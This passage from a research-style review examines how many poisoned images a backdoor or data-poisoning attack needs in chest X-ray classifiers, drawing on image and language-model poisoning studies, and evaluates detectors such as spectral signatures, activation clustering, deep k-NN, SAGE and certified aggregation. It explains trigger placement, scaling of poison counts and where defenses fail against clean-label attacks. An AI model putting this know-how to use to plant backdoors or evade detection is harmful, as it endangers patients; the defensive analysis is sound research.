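Gu and colleagues first used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 tiny training images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the images, added a bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, gave the copies false labels and put them in the training set. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of test images. They measured the poison as a fraction of the dataset and stressed that 10% was enough, which on MNIST is about 6,000 images.

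Their second dataset had 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, and the trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed limit signs. It also misclassified a real stop sign near the researchers' office after they stuck a yellow Post-it on it.

These experiments show that backdoors work, but they don't support the claim about dataset size. They used no medical images, neither dataset came close to a million images, and they did not compare a small dataset with a large one. The attacker also ran the training. In some of the digit experiments, the researchers had to change the learning rate or the batch size before the network would learn the backdoor. A technician who can only add scans to a PACS could not make those changes.

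The table's description of the CNN evidence doesn't match the 2017 experiments either. It lists the networks ResNet and DenseNet, variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, and some medical datasets, whereas Gu and colleagues used a small digit-reading network and a traffic sign detector.

The source cited for vision transformers is a 2018 conference paper on "trojaning" neural networks. Vision transformers date from 2020, so the paper can't have tested them. Its attacker has a finished network and all its weights, but no access to the original training data. The attacker designs a trigger around the network's internal responses, works backward from its outputs to construct artificial inputs, and retrains the network on those inputs with and without the trigger. The targets included face and speech recognition networks. Because this attack tampers with a model rather than poisoning a dataset, a hospital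 can't use the paper to estimate how many scans an insider would have to add.

The paper's supplement may contain better support. The journal table cites ten supplementary references without matching them to particular rows, but the preprint, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), lists three for CNNs and one of the same three for vision transformers. Neither version's main text describes what those studies tested or which of them produced the numbers.

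The figure may come from research on large language models (LLMs). A diagram in the preprint puts the minimum for an attack at 100 to 500 samples and lists its sources as LLM poisoning studies and medical AI security research from 2024 and 2025, which would rule out *BadNets* and the trojaning paper as sources. The first row of the journal table lists LLMs with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and 250 to 500 poisoned samples. These numbers match the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), although the row cites a different paper from 2023.

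### The exposure argument

The claim could still be true despite its poor citations, and Abtahi and colleagues give a reason to believe it. Training typically passes through the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned images produce 750 to 1,250 exposures, each of which adjusts the network's weights. They argue that this is enough to embed a backdoor "regardless of the amount of clean data present".

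The arithmetic is right, but it counts only the poisoned images. Over five epochs, the clean ones get far more exposures:

| Training set, including 250 poisoned images | Poisoned exposures | Clean exposures | Clean exposures per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 48,750 | 39 |
| 1 million | 1,250 | 4,998,750 | 3,999 |

The argument also depends on the premise that the extra 4.95 million clean exposures do nothing to undo the poison. That can't be true in general. If labeling software wrongly marked 250 ordinary pneumonia scans as healthy, those scans would also get 1,250 exposures. But in a million-image dataset they would probably have little effect, because thousands of similar scans would carry the correct label.

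An exposure count also leaves out how many different images the network saw. Fifty images seen 25 times and 250 images seen five times both make 1,250 exposures, but a network might memorize the 50 without learning a rule that works on new patients.

### When clean images push back

Clean images counteract the poison only if they contain the feature it relies on. Suppose a network has a feature *z* that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it isn't. As explained earlier, the derivative for a final-layer weight is (*p* − *y*) · *z*. For every clean scan, *z* is 0, so the derivative is 0 and the trigger's weight doesn't change, whether there are ten thousand clean scans or a million.

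A toy calculation shows how the number of poisoned images an attacker needs could be the same for a dataset of any size. The attacker adds the trigger to some pneumonia scans that the network gives a score of 3, which is a probability of 95%, and falsely labels them "no pneumonia". The calculation assumes that only the trigger's weight changes, that the learning rate is 0.01, and that the network updates after every image. Bringing the score down to 0, where the network is undecided, then takes about 395 exposures to the trigger, or 79 images over five epochs. If the developer halves the learning rate, the attacker needs 158 images.

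So the count can be independent of the dataset's size and still depend on how the developer trains the network. Real networks also have to learn to detect the trigger, and many developers use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. A larger dataset means more of these steps between one poisoned image and the next.

The calculation changes if the trigger also occurs naturally. Suppose the attacker uses a metal marker that already appears in 1 in 1,000 scans, with no connection to pneumonia. A dataset of 10,000 scans has about ten clean scans with the marker, and 250 poisoned ones outnumber them. A dataset of a million has about 1,000, so the poisoned scans make up 20% of those with the marker. The attacker would have to add more poisoned scans as the dataset grew.

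Dilution matters most when there is no trigger. Suppose pneumonia scans from one group of patients make up 0.2% of a dataset, and an attacker adds 250 more from the same group with the label "no pneumonia". If the network can't tell the added scans from the originals, the probability of pneumonia it predicts for them settles at the share labeled "pneumonia". With 10,000 original scans, 20 of the group's scans are labeled correctly and 250 incorrectly, so the probability falls to 7%. With a million, 2,000 are labeled correctly, so it falls only to 89%. The attacker would need more than 2,000 poisoned scans to get it below 50%.

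This is a serious problem for the pneumonia scenario, which combines a million-image dataset with an attack on a demographic group. Carefully altering the pixels might give each poisoned image more effect than plain label flipping would, but those 2,000 genuine cases would still counteract the attack.

Clean-label backdoors probably fall in between. Clean scans don't contain the trigger, but they weaken this kind of attack by making the network better at recognizing healthy lungs. If a larger dataset reduced the network's error on a healthy scan with the trigger from 0.10 to 0.02, each exposure would move the trigger's weight a fifth as far, and the attacker might need about five times as many exposures.

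### A near-constant number in language models

The best evidence for a fixed count comes from experiments on text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

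The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack also began to work at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents.

The next experiments tested fine-tuning, which is closer to how most hospitals would adapt a network. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and a backdoor that made it answer in German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. The model saw each sample only once, so fewer than 100 exposures were enough. These experiments therefore did not find a threshold of 750 to 1,250 exposures.

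They also fitted a formula to these results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned samples:

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

The number needed for a given success rate grows very slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. According to the formula, going from 1,000 samples to 100,000 raises the number needed for 80% success from 32 to 37. Both numbers are lower than the experiments found, so the formula is more useful for the trend than for the count. The researchers caution that many other formulas could fit the same data.

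Other settings mattered much more than dataset size. In the German experiment with 1,000 samples, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90. In a separate experiment, putting many poisoned samples in the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates.

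These results fit the toy calculation well. The triggers were strings that almost never appear in ordinary text, so the clean data gave the model little information about them. But the experiments were an easier test for the attack than a growing medical dataset would be. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that carried a trigger, they matched the number of refused harmful requests to the number of poisoned ones, so only the harmless requests increased as the dataset grew. The radiology equivalent would be to enlarge a pneumonia dataset with knee scans, whereas real pneumonia datasets gain more pneumonia cases as they grow.

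Further training on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, even though nearly 10,000 unrelated clean samples had failed to prevent it. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the corrective samples came after the poison instead of being mixed in with it. They still suggest that the content of the clean data matters more than the amount.

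The results may also not carry over to X-rays because, in the models trained from scratch, model size and the amount of text mostly grew together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden some of the effect of diluting the poison with more clean text. The researchers did train the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. That is only a fourfold range, whereas a radiology developer might train the same DenseNet on anywhere from 10,000 to a million scans.

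### What happens as image datasets grow

Abtahi and colleagues cite Schwarzschild and colleagues for the view that percentages are a poor way to measure poisoning. Schwarzschild and colleagues do argue this, but they don't claim that only the number of poisoned images matters. In their tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, they increased both the number of poisoned images and the size of the dataset, keeping the poison fraction at 1%. All four attacks were meant to leave labels correct.

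| Poisoned images / training set | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 200 / 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 400 / 40,000 | 80% | 43% | 68% | 62% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

If only the fraction of poisoned images mattered, each attack's success rate would stay about the same from top to bottom. The convex polytope attack instead went from always working with five poisoned images to working only 26% of the time with 500, presumably because the number of clean images had also grown 100-fold. This drop is also hard to explain if only the count matters and clean data is irrelevant, because more poison should then help, or at least not hurt.

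The clean-label backdoor results fit Abtahi and colleagues' range of 200 to 400 images much better. The attack barely worked with 200 images and usually worked with 400. But the dataset also doubled in size between those two tests, so the experiment can't show whether 400 images would have worked in a set of 20,000 or a million.

The jump also depended on the setup. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test with four attacks under the same conditions, training only the final layer of a network already trained on other photographs. The clean-label backdoor succeeded 1% of the time with either 250 or 500 poisoned images, and none of the four attacks succeeded more than 18% of the time at either count.

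In another test, the training set stayed at 2,500 images and only the number of poisoned images changed. With 250 poisoned images, a tenth of the data, the clean-label backdoor succeeded only 1% of the time and the hidden-trigger backdoor 10%. When the attacker knew the network, the success rate of feature collision rose from 23% with 50 poisoned images to 93% with 250. On unfamiliar networks it reached only 17%, or 69% when the attacker prepared the images on several networks at once. An insider with only general knowledge of the model would be closer to these last two cases.

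They also poisoned 250 images in TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs, and trained networks from scratch. Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of the convex polytope attack, did best, succeeding on 44% of targets. Gradient matching succeeded on 32%, and both backdoor attacks failed every time. There were only 25 trials, so these percentages are rough.

Small numbers of poisoned images are more plausible when the attacker can use false labels. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) used a dataset of about 4,000 flower photographs and replaced a tenth of one class (67 to 98 images, depending on the class) with relabeled images that carried a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 60% of the time for several combinations of network and trigger, but one of the three networks, NasNet-Mobile, was far more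 resistant. Whether a given number of poisoned images is enough can therefore depend on which network the developer chose.

Some results described earlier suggest that hundreds of poisoned images can matter in a very large dataset. Geiping and colleagues' attack on ImageNet, which used correct labels and no trigger, usually worked with somewhat over 500 poisoned images in more than a million. This supports the general idea better than *BadNets* or the trojaning paper does. But each attack targeted a single known photograph, and the researchers did not test whether the number of poisoned images needed would change with the size of the dataset.

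The medical experiments don't settle the question either, because most of them poisoned at least 5% of the data. Nikulins and colleagues' attack on a skin cancer classifier used 335 poisoned images, which is within the range, but those images also made up at least 5% of the data.

### What the range is good for

The range is reasonable as a warning. A developer shouldn't dismiss 300 suspicious scans just because they make up 0.03% of the data, particularly if they share an unusual mark and have false labels. For that kind of attack, both the mathematics and the language model results suggest that a large dataset may offer little protection.

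The figure of 200 to 400 images is a poor safety threshold. Feature collision has worked with one image when the developer trained only the final layer, so a hospital that found only 50 poisoned scans could not assume its model was safe. Even if it found 400, it would have to test the trained model for a backdoor, because the scans might not have created one.

The range of 200 to 400 images shouldn't be used to predict harm to a demographic group, because no study cited for it measured such harm. Clean data should also help most against attacks without a trigger. Even an attack on a single target can be fragile. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target photograph from left to right, feature collision's success rate dropped from 92% to 7%. To harm a whole group, an attacker would need the error to carry over to thousands of scans from people the attacker has never seen.

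### An experiment that could settle it

To test the claim, researchers would need to vary the number of poisoned scans and the size of the dataset separately. The NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC chest X-ray collections described earlier together contain over 500,000 usable images. Researchers could draw training sets of 10,000, 50,000, 200,000 and 500,000 images from them, with each smaller set contained in the next. They could train models on each set with 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 poisoned scans added, and matching models on the same sets without poisoned scans.

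They would need to test at least three attacks:

- a trigger with false labels
- a trigger with correct labels
- correct labels and no trigger, aimed at pneumonia in one age or sex group

Repeating each combination five times gives 360 poisoned models and 20 clean ones. The researchers should use standard training methods, including random crops, and fix them in advance. They should also put all of a patient's scans in either the training data or the test data, and measure success on patients from a hospital that contributed no training scans. For the attack without a trigger, they would measure how much more often the poisoned models miss pneumonia in the chosen group than the clean models do.

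The number of epochs complicates the comparison between dataset sizes. If every model trains for five epochs, those with 500,000 scans get 50 times as many updates as those with 10,000, but equalizing the number of updates means that models with larger datasets train on each poisoned scan fewer times. Running part of the experiment both ways would show how much this matters.

The main result would be the number of poisoned scans needed to reach some chosen effect, such as a 50% attack success rate. Call it *B*, and fit

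*B* = *c* · *n*^γ

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *c* is a constant. If only the count matters, γ is 0. If only the fraction matters, γ is 1. Suppose an attack needs 300 scans in a dataset of 10,000. With 500,000, it would still need 300 if γ were 0, about 2,100 if γ were 0.5, and 15,000 if γ were 1. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5-turbo corresponds to a γ of about 0.03 over the range they tested.

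Confirming the claim of 200 to 400 images for a given attack would require a γ close to 0 and a *B* within that range for more than one kind of network. The answer could easily differ between the three attacks. I would guess that γ is near 0 for a trigger with false labels and well above 0 for the attack on a patient group. If so, pooling scans from many hospitals would protect patients from the attack on a patient group but not from the trigger with false labels.

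## Detecting and removing poisoned scans

Developers normally check a classifier by measuring its overall accuracy on scans it did not train on. This is a poor way to find poisoning. Suppose there are 10,000 test scans, the attack targets 1% of them, and the poisoned model misreads 80% of those. These 80 errors lower accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. If an unpoisoned model would have misread 10 of those 80 scans, accuracy falls by only 0.7 points. A developer who saw accuracy go from 94.5% to 93.8% after retraining would probably blame the new data or chance.

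A backdoor may not lower test accuracy at all, because ordinary test scans don't carry the trigger.

### Testing patient groups separately

Subgroup testing measures performance separately for groups such as women over 70 or patients from one hospital. If the 100 targeted scans all came from one such group, accuracy within it would fall from 90% to 20%, which would be hard to overlook. The hospital would also know whose scans to reread.

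Small groups give uncertain results, though. If a model catches 18 of 20 pneumonias in a group, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Twenty cases are still enough to reveal a collapse to 20%, since the model would catch only about four of them. But the developer would need about 85 cases for an 80% chance of noticing a smaller drop, from 90% to 80%.

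Testing many groups requires more cases in each one. With two sexes, five age bands and four hospitals, there are 40 groups, and about two will look abnormal by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A threshold strict enough to prevent that requires about 170 pneumonia cases per group, or 6,800 in total. If one test scan in ten shows pneumonia, the developer needs 68,000 test scans, and more if some groups are rarer than others.

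The developer also has to think to check the group the attacker targeted. Hospitals record age and sex, but an attack on patients with pacemakers would barely show in results broken down by those categories. The test labels also have to come from someone the attacker can't influence. If the same insider relabeled the group's pneumonia scans as healthy in the test set, the poisoned model's errors would count as correct answers.

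### How long an attack might last

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that discovering a poisoned pneumonia detector would take 6 to 12 months, but they did not measure this. Their paper also gives 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems that pass standard validation, more than a year for federated learning, and "12-24+ months" in its conclusions.

The true figure would depend heavily on whether anyone checks the model's answers. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 pneumonias a year, 20 of them in the targeted group, and the model's sensitivity in that group has dropped from 90% to 20%. If staff checked every answer against the final diagnosis, they would see about four misses in the first five cases from that group, within roughly three months. At the original 10% miss rate, four or more misses in five cases would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. If nobody checked, the errors could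 continue until someone replaced the model.

### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

A developer can search the training data for poisoned images instead of waiting for errors. Two methods from 2018 are still common reference points. Both rely on the strong response to the trigger that a network learns from poisoned data. This response tends to separate the poisoned images from the others in feature space.

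Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the first of these. The developer trains a network on the suspect data and takes the feature vectors *f*(*x*) of all images with the same label. The next step is to find their average *m* and the direction *v* along which they vary most. Each image then gets a score:

score = ((*f*(*x*) − *m*) · *v*)²

The developer removes the highest-scoring images from each class and retrains the model from scratch. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the developer thinks the data might contain.

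Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate poisoned images from clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. With 5% poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. With 0.025%, the share in the million-image scenario, they must be about 155σ apart. The method might still work at shorter distances, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

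The tests used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 images that carried a trigger and a false label. In the main results, one round of filtering left between 0 and 57 of them. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for an unpoisoned network. The same calculation didn't work on raw pixels.

Filtering this way throws out many clean images. With an assumed maximum of 250 poisoned images, the rule removes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed are clean. Accuracy stayed at 92% to 93%, but CIFAR-10 has 5,000 similar images in every class, and a medical dataset may have very few examples of some diseases.

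Abtahi and colleagues recommend spectral signatures and input validation as the main defenses in their pneumonia scenario. Spectral signatures seem poorly suited to an attack without a trigger, since Tran and colleagues tested them only on backdoors with false labels.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). This method also starts by training a network on the suspect data. For each class, the developer takes the outputs of the last hidden layer, compresses them to about ten numbers per image, and uses a standard algorithm to split the images into two clusters. The algorithm always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the developer must then check whether either contains poisoned images.

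One way to tell whether a class is poisoned is to compare the sizes of its two clusters. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30, whereas in a poisoned class the smaller cluster held about as many images as had been poisoned. A slower but more reliable way is to retrain the network without one cluster and then run it on the images left out. If it mostly gives them a different label from the one in the training data, they are probably poisoned.

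Chen and colleagues detected close to 100% of the poisoned examples among handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, in tests where at least 10% of the target class was poisoned. The method needs no trusted data. But every poisoned example in these tests had a false label, and the retraining check relies on labels being false. A healthy chest X-ray with a trigger and a correct "no pneumonia" label could easily pass, because a new network would also classify it as healthy.

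Real classes often mix several kinds of image, so both groups of researchers tested their methods on merged classes. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets", and their filter left at most six poisoned images. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9, and their method still correctly identified over 99% of images as clean or poisoned. The "no pneumonia" class in a hospital dataset is probably more varied than either merged class, since it can include normal lungs, heart failure, tumors and old scars.

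### Both detectors on chest X-rays

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested the two methods on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of chest X-rays shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. The attack put a 3 × 3 white square in the corner of some training images and changed their labels, which for the X-rays meant relabeling pneumonia as normal.

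Tamang's fused score combines the two detectors by averaging a rank and a flag for each image. The rank, from 0 to 1, is the image's position within its class by spectral score. The flag is 1 if the image falls in the smaller cluster of its class and that cluster holds no more than 35% of the class, and 0 otherwise.

Tamang ran each setting five times. In this table, AUROC measures how well the scores rank poisoned images above clean ones.

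| Dataset and poisoned share | Attack success rate | Spectral AUROC | Poison found by clustering | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

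Poisoning 1% of the X-rays (about 47 of 4,708) was enough to make the backdoor work almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary X-rays was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% without poison. The accuracy of unpoisoned models varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, so a drop of 0.8 points would have been within normal variation.

At 10% poisoning, Tamang measured an AUROC of 0.894 for the spectral scores on X-rays, close to the roughly 0.90 that a perfect ordering within each class would give. Poisoned images made up 28% of the "normal" class, so even a perfect ordering would spread their ranks from 0.72 to 1, and many clean pneumonia images rank that high within their own class. Most of the benefit of fusion seems to come from the clustering flag, which identifies the class that contains the poison. The study doesn't establish that the fused score beats clustering alone.

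Tamang also tried counting an image as poisoned only if both detectors flagged it. In the one run reported in detail, this found 61.7% of the poisoned images, while clustering alone found all of them, and neither method flagged any clean images.

Both detectors failed on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. At that rate, half of the target class was poisoned, which is above the 35% limit, and clustering flagged nothing. Tamang does not explain the spectral failure, but it may follow from the formula. When half of a class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned images, so both are about equally far from it and get similar scores.

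Clustering also wrongly flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, though it flagged none in the other three. One X-ray model trained with 10% poison was only 46.8% accurate, worse than answering "pneumonia" every time. The cause of the false alarms and the low accuracy is unknown.

The study is good evidence that these methods can find a crude backdoor in chest X-rays. But scaled to an X-ray 1,024 pixels wide, the trigger would be a white square about 110 pixels across, which a person could find by eye. Tamang didn't test poison with correct labels or attacks designed to avoid detection. Some of the methods in this section are less effective against adaptive attackers, who plan around a particular defense.

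### Poisoned scans with correct labels

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter for feature collision and convex polytope attacks. The filter relies on where poisoned images sit in feature space, where an X-ray correctly labeled "no pneumonia" might be surrounded mostly by pneumonia scans.

For each training image, the deep k-NN filter finds the *k* nearest images in feature space and removes the image if its label isn't the most common among them. The number *k* should be more than twice the number of poisoned images, so that they make up less than half of the neighbors. Developers don't know how many images are poisoned, so "Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks" recommends setting *k* to between one and two times the size of the largest class.

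On CIFAR-10, the filter caught 799 of 800 feature collision images and all 510 convex polytope images, and none of the attacks worked afterward. It also removed 0.6% of the clean images in the feature collision tests and 4.3% in the convex polytope tests.

The filter has done worse against other versions of the attacks. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, retested it on CIFAR-10 against feature collision, gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope. The filter detected on average only 19 to 219 of the 500 poisoned images, depending on the attack and how much it could change the pixels. One possible reason is that tighter limits on pixel changes left more poisoned images near their own class. The filter still reduced attack success to between 0% and 20%, so removing only some of the poisoned images can prevent most attacks.

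Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, starts from a few images that an expert has already confirmed as clean or poisoned. They used 22 for CIFAR-10, with two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate public dataset converts every image into features. Each unchecked image *i* then gets an estimated probability of being poisoned:

*g*ᵢ = Σⱼ e^(τ·sim(*i*, *j*)) *g*ⱼ / Σⱼ e^(τ·sim(*i*, *j*))

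Here *j* runs over the 22 checked images, and *g*ⱼ is 1 for a poisoned one and 0 for a clean one. The similarity, sim, is at most 1, and τ controls how much more the closest matches count. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.7 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned example then counts 13.5 times as much as a clean one, and the estimate is 57%. SAGE removes images with estimates of 50% or more, so it would remove this one. If the similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.85, the estimate would be 41% and SAGE would keep the image.

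Against the three attacks without triggers, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, and no more than 5% of the attacks still succeeded. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, of which 35% to 51% were clean. On TinyImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but attack success still fell from 30% to 10%.

The researchers also tested clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training images. One was Narcissus, which uses an optimized trigger. The others used Nguyen and colleagues' method of poisoning the images that are hardest to classify. SPECTRE is a later refinement of spectral signatures.

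| Backdoor | Success with no defense | After activation clustering | After SPECTRE | After SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Hard images, corner patch | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Hard images, blended picture | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Hard images, faint stripes | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Activation clustering did almost nothing against three of the four attacks, so the near-perfect detection in Tamang's X-ray experiment may not extend to poison with correct labels.

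SAGE did better, but it needs at least a couple of confirmed poisoned images, which may be hard to find. If 300 scans in a million are poisoned, an expert who recognized every one would have to inspect about 6,700 scans to find two. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. At that rate, an inspector would have to check almost 48,000 scans to find two. SAGE is more useful after an incident, when an investigator already has some of the attacker's scans.

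Nobody has shown that this method works on X-rays. The researchers trained its features on everyday photographs and warn that it may perform worse on medical images.

### Looking for signs in the finished model

A hospital that buys a model usually can't inspect the training data, but it may be able to examine the model. One master's thesis tested this approach on chest X-ray models trained with flipped labels. A second classifier, trained on features extracted from explanations of the models' answers, distinguished poisoned models from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86.

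That is promising for research but too inaccurate for routine screening. With typical score distributions, a threshold that caught 80% of poisoned models would also flag about 25% of clean ones. If 1 model in 100 were poisoned, about 30 of every 31 alarms would be false. The method also doesn't identify which training scans to remove. Another defense in the same thesis adds harmless noise to images during training. It had worked on other kinds of images, but models trained with it had limited accuracy on chest X-rays.

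Some defenses change each scan just before the model classifies it. *Poisoned Lung* (2026), another thesis, tested a method called ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image slightly and adds a blank border so that a trigger no longer appears where it did during training. ShrinkPad weakened some but not all of the chest X-ray backdoors tested, which used a patch of pixels, a smooth warp or a change to the image's frequencies.

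Comparing several models is another option. Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025), in *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY*, proposed a system that shows clinicians the separate answers of many different models instead of one combined answer. They built it to reveal bias and uncertainty, not to detect attacks. They demonstrated it with more than 30 language models on invented written cases and used no scans.

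Abtahi and colleagues later proposed using MEDLEY against poisoning. A hospital would run its current pneumonia detector beside the two previous versions and models from other vendors. It would learn how often they normally disagree, then look for a sudden rise in disagreement in one patient group. The researchers call this proposal "unvalidated" and say nobody has assessed its clinical feasibility or how much computing it would need.

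Comparing a model's outputs with those of older versions or other vendors' models could, in principle, reveal poisoning. If the models normally disagree on 5% of scans, a hospital would expect about five disagreements in a group of 100. A poisoned model that missed 80 of them would stand out, even before anyone knew the true diagnoses. But older versions would be no help if the attacker had poisoned them too, and different vendors could have trained their models on the same poisoned public dataset. An improved model would also disagree with its predecessors, so radiologists would still have to find out which was right.

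### Provenance records

A provenance record lists where a scan came from, who added it, who assigned the label and what has happened to it since. It can include a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if a single pixel does. If the scanner or PACS stores this code when the scan arrives, a developer can check months later that the training copy is identical. If software has converted the scan to another format, the developer has to repeat the conversion from the original and compare the results.

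These checks would expose a scan that somebody added or altered after export from the PACS, but not one that an insider altered before the system calculated the code. An unbroken record also doesn't prove that a label is right.

Records also make statistical checks more powerful by letting a developer examine each hospital's scans separately. In the scenario with 50 hospitals, if all the scans belonged to one class, the distance that Tran and colleagues' theorem requires would fall from about 155σ to 22σ. If the developer concluded that one contributor was malicious, the records would also show which scans to remove before retraining.

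Abtahi and colleagues name provenance tracking as a countermeasure for transplant data and purchased models, but they don't test it or list it among the defenses for their pneumonia scenario. They note that hospital archives often lack provenance tracking.

Poisoned scans are harder to detect and remove in federated learning because the coordinator never sees any of the images. Abtahi and colleagues recommend Byzantine-robust aggregation, which combines the hospitals' weight changes while limiting the effect of unusual ones. In the same paper, they also call it inadequate against sophisticated attacks.

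### Defenses with a guarantee

Certified defenses guarantee that a given answer would stay the same if an attacker had added no more than a certain number of images, without trying to find the poisoned ones.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced a simple way to limit the effect of poisoned images. A fixed rule assigns each training image to one of *k* separate parts, using only the image and its label. The developer trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned image can therefore affect only a limited number of models and votes, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains.

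Suppose 800 of 1,000 models answer "pneumonia" and 200 answer "no pneumonia". An added image can change at most one vote. With 299 changed votes, "pneumonia" still wins by 501 to 499. In general, the answer is safe against

*r* = (*n*₁ − *n*₂ − 1)/2, rounded down

added images, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. An altered image can count twice, because it disappears from one part and may turn up in another.

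Certifying that 400 added scans (the top of the 200 to 400 range) couldn't have changed an answer therefore takes at least 801 models, even if they all agree. If they split 80% to 20%, it takes 1,335. With a million-scan dataset, each of those 1,335 models would have about 750 scans to learn from, but with a dataset of 10,000, each would have only seven or eight. Models trained on so little data would be much less accurate, and a certificate doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, only that this amount of poison couldn't have changed it.

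Later work improves the trade-off somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each image to train several models. If the attacker can only flip labels, a version in the original paper gets substantially better results by training every model on all the images, but giving each model labels for only a few of them.

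Theory suggests a limit to such improvements. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to get an answer right, the best possible defense for a dataset of *N* examples tolerates roughly *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If *n* were 1,000, that defense would tolerate about 1,000 poisoned scans in a dataset of a million and about 10 in a dataset of 10,000. If the conjecture is right, a larger dataset offers protection, provided the developer uses it in this way.

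### When a rare disease looks like poison

All of the filters look for unusual images, and scans of rare diseases are unusual too. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 scans includes 200 that show a rare lung disease, and a filter removes 1,000 clean scans. If it removed clean scans at random, it would remove about two of the 200. If it flagged scans of the disease as poisoned, it could remove nearly all 200, and the model would then miss the disease in patients. Overall accuracy would hardly change, so the developer might not notice.

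Deep k-NN can remove scans of a rare disease simply because there are so few of them. If the disease has its own label and *k* is 5,000, each scan has at most 199 neighbors with the same label. The other 4,801 or more will outvote them unless they are spread over many labels. Peri and colleagues found that their defense worked less well when the attacked class was less than about 70% as large as the others. Copying images in the small class until the classes were equal in size fixed this in their tests. Copying wouldn't help with an unusual form of pneumonia that shares the label "pneumonia" with thousands of ordinary cases.

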